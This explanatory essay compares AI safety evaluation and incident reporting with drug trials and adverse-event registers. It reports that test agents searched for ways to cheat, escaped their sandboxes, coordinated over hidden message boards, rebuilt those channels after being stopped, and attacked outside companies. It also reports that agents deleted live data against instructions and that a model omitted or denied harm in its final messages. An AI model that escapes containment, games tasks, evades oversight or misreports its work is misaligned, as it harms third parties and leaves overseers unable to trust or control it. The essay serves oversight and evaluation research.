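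Disclosure can still help other people find the weakness. In the o3 report, OpenAI gave the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on the virology test, which suggested that o3 was no more capable in this area. But OpenAI also disclosed that the model had to pick only one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Because OpenAI had disclosed the format, readers had much more reason to suspect that the tie might be due to an easy test than if it had published only the two scores.

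This kind of correction depends on someone with the skill to notice the flaw and the means to run a better test. It may also come too late to inform the decision to release a model, although the developer can still add safeguards afterward. SecureBio, for example, published its recommended method after the o3 report.

A checklist could make a weak test more persuasive. A busy official might see 28 satisfied criteria and assume that the model had passed 28 safety checks. STREAM's scores would be less misleading if developers presented them with an outside reviewer's assessment of the tests.

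STREAM is also weak against selective reporting, because graders score only the tests that appear in the report. Suppose a developer runs ten tests and gets worrying results on three. If it leaves those three out and describes the other seven perfectly, it can score higher than a competitor that reports all ten but omits a few details. STREAM does require developers to mention other important evidence behind their conclusions, but a reader can't check whether they have.

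## What can a register of AI incidents show?

None of the AI reporting standards includes a way to report harm that nobody was testing for. Medicine records such harm one way while a drug is in a trial and another way once it is on sale, and the two kinds of record support very different conclusions.

Trial staff record every adverse event and know how many people received each treatment, so they can compare rates between treatments, as they could for vomiting in the malaria trial. While a large trial is running, a monitoring board of outside experts usually reviews these counts and can recommend stopping the trial.

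Once a drug is on sale, nobody follows every patient. Registers such as FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System, depend largely on doctors and patients who choose to send in a report. These registers don't show how many people took the drug or how many had a reaction that nobody reported. Their advantage is that reports can come from far more people than a trial could enroll. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 50,000, but if a million people take the drug, about 20 will have it.

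Knowing how many patients were in a trial doesn't help readers if the published report leaves out the harms. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of trial articles in six leading medical journals. Of those articles, 27.1% gave no information on severe adverse events.

### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study looked intensively for drug reactions and compared what it found with what doctors had reported to the register. In the median study, 94% of the reactions were unreported.

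Doctors do not reliably report even the worst drug reactions. In five hospital studies of more serious reactions, the median share that went unreported was 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and the national program received reports of only 4%.

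Multiplying the number of reports can't reliably correct for underreporting, because estimates of the unreported share vary too much. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for about 17 reactions. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so a report could easily stand for 6 reactions or for 50. Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Reports to the FDA of serious reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, much faster than prescriptions did. Drugs may have become more dangerous, or doctors may have become more willing to report, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

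### A lead from 1,000 reports

Drug regulators can still learn something by comparing reports with each other. The proportional reporting ratio shows whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The same calculation works for AI agents. In this invented register, one agent has 1,000 reports and all other agents together have 20,000:

| | Deleted data | Other problems | All reports |
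|---|---|---|---|
| This agent | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other agents | c = 100 | d = 19,900 | 20,000 |

The ratio is

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (30 / 1,000) / (100 / 20,000) = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6.

Deleted data accounts for 3% of the reports about this agent and 0.5% of the reports about the others, a ratio of 6. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate a drug and a reaction when there are at least three reports of the pair, the ratio is at least 2, and chance would rarely produce the result. This agent easily meets these criteria, since the 95% confidence interval for its ratio runs from about 4 to 9.

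The ratio can be six even if the agent deletes data no more often than the others. Suppose it has carried out 3 million tasks and the other agents 10 million. Then both have one reported deletion per 100,000 tasks. The ratio is high only because the agent's users report other problems less often, about once per 3,000 tasks compared with once per 500 for the others. A register without usage figures can't distinguish this agent from one that deletes data more often.

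The ratio is more useful than a raw count because it stays the same if users of one agent report every kind of problem twice as often. But publicity usually concerns one kind of harm. If a famous deletion prompts 30 more users to report old deletions, the ratio rises to almost 12 even though the agent hasn't changed. The next step after a high ratio is therefore to read the reports, remove duplicates, ask the developer for usage figures and test the agent.

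### Catalogs of AI incidents

The best-known AI counterparts rely mostly on published accounts. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, which people can submit and editors review. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI Incidents Monitor that gathers incidents from the news. A newer catalog, the Agent Incident Registry, labels 487 records involving AI agents (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*).

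Wang and colleagues also built their own catalog of 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic's products were involved in 53, OpenAI's in 50 and Google's in 22. These counts are a poor guide to whose agents are safest. They probably reflect how many people use each company's products and how openly it reports incidents, and the totals for Anthropic and OpenAI include incidents from the companies' own tests.

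A catalog can still show what kinds of harm to test for. Of the incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for rebuilding, 72 caused harm in ordinary use, and 62 of these had no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its task and missed an everyday hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Of the 89 incidents that researchers had demonstrated on real products, 88 involved an attacker. This suggests that safety researchers concentrate too much on attacks. However, an owner will notice a deleted database sooner than stolen data, so the catalog probably misses more attacks than accidents.

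### When the test itself does harm

An AI agent can harm outsiders before its release. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers a series of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in 2026. The largest incident affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from the internet. Some agents received impossible tasks. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and later read the agents' messages, these agents looked for a way to cheat and noticed agents in other sandboxes through a shared software repository. One opened a message board, which about 1,200 agents used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Of those agents,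 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) says that Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found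 no attempt to conceal what they did.

Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, as reported by CNN (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026) and The Indian Express (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

It makes sense to treat these incidents as adverse events in a trial. A trial team records a harm before deciding who was at fault, and doing the same here would avoid a long argument over whether to blame the model or the person who configured the network. A developer also knows how many test runs it started, so it can publish an incident rate, which an ordinary incident database can't provide.

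The rate needs careful interpretation because the 700 attackers, out of tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's tests, shared a message board. Their failures were therefore not independent, much like 700 infections from one contaminated water supply. The next test might have no attackers or several thousand. For agents that can communicate, the number of test campaigns with an escape may be more informative than the share of agents that escaped.

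### Who could stop the test?

A clinical trial's monitoring board is independent, but OpenAI monitored its own tests. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a timeline in which agents caused an outage and OpenAI then found, weeks before the attack, that they were coordinating through shared systems. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

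Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also voluntarily paused some internal work on Astra, a model it believed might be capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, until it had better security. But in both cases the people deciding whether to continue worked for the company that wanted the model.

The outside investigators of the attack had much less power than a monitoring board. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, began work after the damage was done. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI gave them access to 18 days of records, from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, which a board would need to know before allowing a test to resume.

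A government body could do this job, but its own tests would also need independent monitoring, since the UK AI Security Institute ran one of the tests that got out of control in July.

A board that meets once a month would also be too slow. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first part of the Hugging Face incident, an agent posted on the message board 62 seconds after the first agent had started. Shutting down the test therefore has to be automatic. Before the test, the evaluators could list the events that will trigger a shutdown, such as any connection to an outside address. The board would approve the list, read the logs after a shutdown and decide whether the test may restart. It could be a small outside group under contract, as long as the developer couldn't overrule it or limit which logs it sees.

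### What the law requires developers to report

Three sets of rules cover the most capable general-purpose models:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, with deadlines by type of incident | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The AI Office |
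| California's SB 53 | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

Article 73 of the AI Act is a separate rule for high-risk systems, which are AI products used in sensitive areas such as hiring. The European Commission expected the rule to apply from August 2026 and wants it to align with the OECD's incident reporting framework where possible.

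California's triggers for incident reporting are narrow. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

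The Hugging Face attack arguably did not meet the fourth definition. It isn't clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to finish the task, and a break-in with limited damage may not show a higher risk of catastrophe. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at an August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

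Under SB 53, a developer has to interpret the model's behavior before it knows whether it must report anything, which is almost the reverse of adverse event reporting in a trial. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous areas or show that safeguards failed. OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but now also wants a stronger law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

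European law has a different gap, because Article 55 applies only once a developer has placed a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal says the Code's duties apply throughout a model's life, which would include testing, but the Code is voluntary. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

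### What developers have filed so far

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. It later filed an incident report on another case, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and passed messages to each other there, making about 18,000 posts in two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Outside researchers had found the agents. A duty to report can't help if the developer never notices the incident, and many drug reactions are missing from registers partly because they also go unnoticed.

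In a third case, known as RubyGems, OpenAI had not sent a formal report when Euractiv published *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. According to the article, the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

The AI Office also began requesting information itself in October, when it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for providing incomplete information.

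California has published no incident data yet. Developers and members of the public can report incidents through a confidential portal, and the state's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027. It will be anonymized, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) points out. The summary could still show which kinds of incident are common, but nobody could use it to calculate a reporting ratio for a particular model.

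The reports may not contain much information. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a report must include the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The number of runs or users isn't required. An investigator would need much more to find the cause.

Disclosing an incident can also hurt a company. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state may well be right, but other developers will notice that OpenAI had disclosed its role voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine some reports so that they aren't punished for looking for problems. Drug registers involve the same trade-off between getting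 more reports and letting the public see who is responsible.

### Exposing agents to the same hazard again

When a patient develops a rash on a new drug, the doctor may stop the drug and see whether the rash clears. If it returns when the patient takes the drug again, the drug is probably the cause. Doctors seldom give a drug again after a dangerous reaction. Repeating an incident with an AI agent is much safer, because researchers can rebuild the situation offline with fake data and run it as often as they like.

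Wang and colleagues did this in November 2026 with ROGUE-AI, a system that uses AI agents to find reports, check them and build the experiments. They traced each of the 253 incidents to the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two contradicted their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. In one of those two, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Nearly a third of the records needed correcting, so anyone who computes statistics from news stories should check the stories first.

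They then built 108 replications of 96 incidents. One is based on a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database although the user had forbidden changes. In the replication, an agent must fix a bug in an application whose tests use the live database. If the agent runs the tests to check its work, it wipes 1,206 records. In the matched control, the task is the same but the tests use a temporary database. The two versions should differ only in the hazard that the incident report blames, so a difference in harm is evidence that the hazard is the cause.

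A program checks the files, messages and payments after each run to decide whether harm occurred, so the result doesn't depend on an LLM judge or the agent's own account. In 77 of 136 harmful runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

Wang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models and one each from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, with three runs of each version. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 control runs. The estimated effect of the hazards is therefore

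64/357 − 1/549 ≈ 0.179 − 0.002 = 0.177,

or about 18 percentage points. Across the five models, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. This is strong evidence that the hazards cause harm in these simulations. It isn't an estimate of how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because every replication comes from a situation that had already gone wrong.

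Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained only 2%. A developer can therefore learn more by testing one model in many situations than by testing many models in a few.

The experiments also suggest that warning a model about a specific hazard can reduce harm. The tests used the replications that each model had failed most often. When a warning after each tool's output named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, but the other four models still caused harm in up to 62%. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, all five still caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs.

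### What the 89% includes

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but that figure combines quite different results:

| Result | Replications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five main models caused the harm | 57 | 53% |
| Only older or weaker models caused it | 23 | 21% |
| A model caused it only in later rounds, after changes to the replication | 16 | 15% |
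| No model caused it | 12 | 11% |

The more relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to release a model like the five main ones is 53%. Even that figure rests on a lenient standard, because one harmful run is enough to count. Only 32 of the 108 replications (30%) showed a statistically significant difference between the two versions.

Wang and colleagues allowed only changes that gave the agent more turns, removed something the incident report didn't mention, or restored a detail it did mention. They made the same changes to the controls. Still, a team that keeps adjusting an experiment until it works will succeed more often than one that runs it once.

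The rebuilt incidents also differ from the real ones in ways that are hard to check. Most reports leave out the agent's instructions and the conversation before the mistake, so the builders filled the gaps with neutral defaults and reconstructed the mechanism when a report gave none. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the incident repeated. Seven replications, including five that the study counted as statistically supported, also lacked a control that differed only in the hazard.

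The simulations may not match real products either. Wang and colleagues tried ten of the replications in two commercial coding tools, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both tools repeated the harm in only one of the ten, where they deleted files after copying only empty placeholders for them. In the Replit case, both asked for permission first.

The Hugging Face replication covers only the beginning of that incident. Of 70 agents, 35 had a task they couldn't finish because their decryption key had gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of these 35 posted requests for the key. None of the 70 posted when the file listed a read-only mirror instead. The result supports the claim that access to a shared channel can lead agents to start coordinating, but no agent passed on a key, and the simulation didn't include an escape or an attack.

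A failed replication doesn't rule out the suspected cause. Of the 51 replications that at first failed on the five main models, 11 needed a product detail that the original report left out, such as whether the software automatically loads images. Incident forms could include the exact model version, the instructions, the tools and the events just before the harm. They could also include the original logs, since an agent that deleted a database may later report that the task went well.

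## Can results outlast the model that was tested?

Researchers can rerun a simulated incident on each new model, but a trial with human participants takes months. That delay matters little for a drug, which stays the same molecule through years of trials, but AI developers replace their products much faster. Thomas and colleagues list 20 general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released between August 7, 2025 and May 27, 2026. From a random day in that period, the median wait for the next release was 10.3 days, and the mean was 14.5.

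Those figures combine four companies, each of which replaces its own models more slowly. Anthropic, for example, released six of the 20, on average 48 days apart. Customers may also keep using an older model for months, so a finding about it may stay useful after its successor appears. But an eight-week trial of an Anthropic model would probably have ended after the next model was released.

### When two versions count as the same product

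A model can also change without getting a new name. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. One of them noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its study, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. This person said that such a change during a three-month study could leave researchers "comparing apples and oranges" without knowing it.

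A model can become temporarily unavailable. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reported that the US government had Anthropic's Fable model switched off for about three weeks before allowing it back in mid-2026. An eight-week trial of Fable at that time would have been without its treatment for about three of its eight weeks.

A test may cover a different version of a model from the one released. METR (2026) tested a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, and Anthropic published them with the model's system card on November 9. A later METR report calls the snapshot "Model 3 Early", which suggests it wasn't the final version.

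A company that copies an existing drug usually doesn't have to prove again that the drug works. Instead, it has to show that the copy produces similar levels of the drug in the blood. Typically, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy's levels to the original's must lie between 80% and 125%. This equivalence test works because both products contain the same active molecule, and its level in the blood is a good guide to its effect.

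An evaluator could likewise rerun part of an old test on a new version, after deciding how small a difference in results would count as equivalent. But two versions can be equivalent for one purpose and different for another. A new safety filter might leave a model's math score unchanged while making it refuse most laboratory questions, in which case the old findings about misuse would no longer apply, even though those about math would. Without such a check, it is more cautious to follow *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which advises researchers to pin the model version and treat a single study as evidence about one configuration rather than about AI in general.

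### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Keeping to one model version while producing useful results is hardest in human uplift studies, which borrow most directly from clinical trials. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

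In one trial, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 in the control group could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions. The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks.

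The team followed most of the trial rules. It registered the study before the participants began work, and an independent statistician randomized them. Two couriers who knew the group assignments collected the samples under coded names and shuffled them before anyone assessed them. The participants, however, knew whether they had AI. The team lowered the success threshold for producing the virus after the study but before unblinding, so it couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favor either group.

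| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Growing cells, participants who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The apparent success for AI in the last row comes from an analysis that leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, which weakens the protection of randomization. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

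The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a doubling of the odds of success. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The treatment also changed during the trial. Participants in the AI group got GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Everyone in the group got each model on the same day, so the comparison with the control group remained fair. But the result reflects eight weeks of access to a changing set of models, so we can't attribute it to any one of them.

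Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then the three companies had released eight newer models on Thomas's list, and Google released a ninth the next day. OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, Anthropic from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, and Google from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.

Faster publication would have helped only a little. An organizer of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days when it tested the model before release.

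### What the old result is still good for

Whether the 2025 result applies to newer models depends on why AI didn't help more. A newer model could make a large difference if the chatbot's advice was wrong, but better advice might not change much if the participants mainly lacked manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chat logs and notebooks to examine a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis had counted just four of the 60 people in the AI group as getting this step wrong. The notebooks showed that 27 had used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and another four had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by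 the original count of 56 workable plans.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. The 2025 trial is therefore poor evidence that current models give novices little help. But the reanalysis doesn't show how much they do help, because nobody knows how many people with a correct plan would have failed later for other reasons.

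Some of the trial's findings should last longer. The 6.6% success rate in the control group describes people without AI, so a new model can't make it obsolete. The rate is imprecise because only five of 76 people succeeded, but there was hardly any evidence on this before the trial. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result, although they also saw each other's forecasts.

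### Control groups that don't want to work without AI

A later trial may not be able to recruit the same kind of control group. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that patients who don't receive a trial drug probably can't get it elsewhere, whereas people in a control group can easily open a chatbot. In the biology trial, where researchers blocked AI sites on the participants' laptops, four of the 76 controls reported occasionally using AI to help with the study.

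METR had a worse problem when it tried to repeat a trial on programmers. In the original trial, 16 developers listed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

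METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. This looks like a reversal of the first trial's result within a year, but METR considers the data very weak evidence of how large the change was.

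Developers had become less willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

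Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference on 60 of them and cuts the other 40 to two hours each. The average over all 100 tasks falls to 6.8 hours, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the average with AI over the remaining 70 is about 8.9 hours, and the measured saving is only 11%. Randomization can't correct this, because the developer withholds the tasks before they are assigned.

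The problem gets worse as models improve, so a series of such trials could show flat results while the true effect grew. Paskov and colleagues heard about related difficulties. People get better at using AI, so the same participants would perform differently six months later, and the ordinary tools available to a control group increasingly include AI. If a reviewer asks for results on another model, researchers need a new group of participants, whereas they could simply rerun a benchmark.

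When it is hard to maintain a control group that works without AI, researchers can compare two models instead. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. Everyone worked on the same task, so participants couldn't leave out tasks that didn't suit them, and nobody had to work without AI. Medical researchers similarly compare a new treatment with an existing one when the existing one is good and giving patients a placebo would be wrong. This method doesn't measure how much either model adds to what people can do alone, and it requires the older model to remain available.

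### Registering a test for a model that isn't out yet

For some research, rapid turnover is an advantage. Thomas and colleagues use it to stop teams from trying out an analysis before they register it. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The researchers develop their method on existing models and settle every detail.
2. They register the method, the analysis and a rule that specifies which future models will count.
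3. They wait until a developer releases the first eligible model.
4. They run the registered analysis on that model without changing it.

The rule in step 2 has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise, a researcher who dislikes the result could decide the model was never eligible. The rule can name the model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a limit on unreadable answers.

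To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues needed questions whose answers they knew. In one task, a model had to say which of 100 scientific peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews all dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were. In the other task, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The pairs were arbitrary, so the second day should be lower about half the time. Someone who wanted to sell a diet could still look for a way of asking the question that made the second day seem lower.

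They tried 11 configurations on 20 models, varying the wording of the prompt, the use of examples, the sampling settings and whether the model got one item at a time or ten. A configuration counted as producing a false result if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

Of the 23 false results from the peer reviews that the researchers could follow up, 17 (74%) did not recur when they used the same configuration on the next model. With the diaries, 32 of 44 (73%) did not recur. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on March 25, 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven configurations had given false results on the model just before it, and six of them failed on Grok.

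The diary figure is less impressive than it sounds because 53% is a low threshold. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time, so many of the 44 false results were probably due to chance and unlikely to recur. The published results support this. Overall, 44 of 184 usable results (24%) reached 53%. After a configuration had reached it once, it did so again on the next model in 12 of 44 cases (27%), which is hardly more often. At the usual 5% significance level, the threshold would be 59%. Only two results reached that, and neither recurred.

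The peer reviews are a better test of whether a deliberately chosen prompt can keep working. Overall, 12% of usable results were false, but when one model gave a false result, the next model did too in 26% of cases. Some flaws apparently carry over from one model to the next, perhaps because the prompt itself is misleading.

A real effect is in the data, so it should still appear when the model changes. If people ate less on the second day, any model that can estimate calories should detect the difference. Thomas and colleagues checked this by resampling the diaries so that the second day was truly lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. When one model had detected the effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first did when measured again. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size, which is encouraging but isn't an equivalence test. A bias shared by all models would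 also persist. For instance, if every LLM judge scores long answers too highly, a new judge will repeat the old one's mistake.

Waiting for a newer model isn't enough without the registration. Four of the six models released after March 25 still gave a false result with at least one configuration, so a researcher who was free to search could have found it. Someone could also secretly register several configurations and report only the one that worked. If each has a 27% chance of carrying over, and the chances are independent, five registrations give

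1 − 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.79,

a 79% chance of at least one publishable false result. Registries can reduce this by flagging near-duplicates and eventually making every entry public.

The protocol suits claims about models in general, such as the claim that a deadline makes models more likely to report work they haven't done. If the effect occurs only in the model where the team found it, testing the next model will probably reveal that. One more model is still a small sample, so it makes sense to register several later models too.

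Testing a frozen prompt on the next model doesn't suit a decision about whether to release a particular model. If a developer finds that its new model deceives users, a test on the next model can't show whether this one is safe. The deception might be real but peculiar to the first model, and the protocol would then wrongly count it as a false alarm. A frozen prompt is also a poor way to look for dangerous capabilities. Finally, the developer's staff and outside testers with early access can use the next model before its release, so they can learn the result early.

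### What medicine does when treatments change

Medical researchers also have to test treatments that arrive faster than they can set up new trials. A platform trial lets them add and drop treatments within one continuing trial. A master protocol sets out who can take part, how staff randomize them, what they measure, and when a treatment joins or leaves, and the treatments share a control group. The British RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020, tested a series of COVID-19 treatments this way. Within about three months, its researchers had found that hydroxychloroquine didn't help patients in hospital and that dexamethasone, a steroid, saved lives among those who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

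The organizer of the 2025 biology trial suggests running large trials every six months, or a continuous one that recruits new participants as developers release new models. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model to an existing trial is fairly cheap. The organizer sees the main barrier as a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run such a study day to day. A continuous trial would also need many more participants than the biology trial had. A trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the primary outcome from 6.6% to 13.2%. Testing four models separately would take eight groups, or 2,560 people, while a shared control group would reduce this to five groups, or 1,600 people. At the biology trial's rate of 153 people in eight weeks, testing 1,600 would take more than a year and a half.

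A trial that measured how many steps each person completed would need fewer people, because those who didn't finish would still provide useful data. The trial would also have to compare each model with controls from the same period, since people keep getting better at using AI and the internet keeps changing. Developers would need to keep each model unchanged until its group had finished.

Influenza vaccines are a closer parallel to new model versions. The virus changes so quickly that manufacturers update the vaccine's strains most years, and regulators approve the updates without a new trial of whether they prevent illness. They can do this because the manufacturing process stays the same and earlier studies linked protection to the level of antibodies in the blood, which can be measured quickly. The link is imperfect. In American studies, the vaccine's effectiveness has ranged from about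 20% to 60% from season to season, so researchers measure it every year.

Regulators could approve AI updates in a similar way if they had a short test that predicted the outcome they cared about. They don't have one for biology yet. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but the trial that included o3 among its models found no significant benefit for novices. Doctors have also learned to be careful with quick measures. In the 1980s they gave heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these were associated with sudden death. A large trial later found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

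To establish the link between test scores and uplift for AI, researchers would need both measurements for many models. A trial that lets participants switch between models, as the 2025 trial did, gives only one such pair. Assigning each participant to one of several models would give a pair for each model. The short test also has to remain useful as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer useful, but that a set of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. Those harder tasks would be the natural ones to check against a trial.

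Relying on short tests between trials also assumes that a developer can fix a mistake after release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its benchmark scores suggested, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards. A developer can't do that for copies people have already downloaded, so a model offered for download needs stronger evidence before its release.

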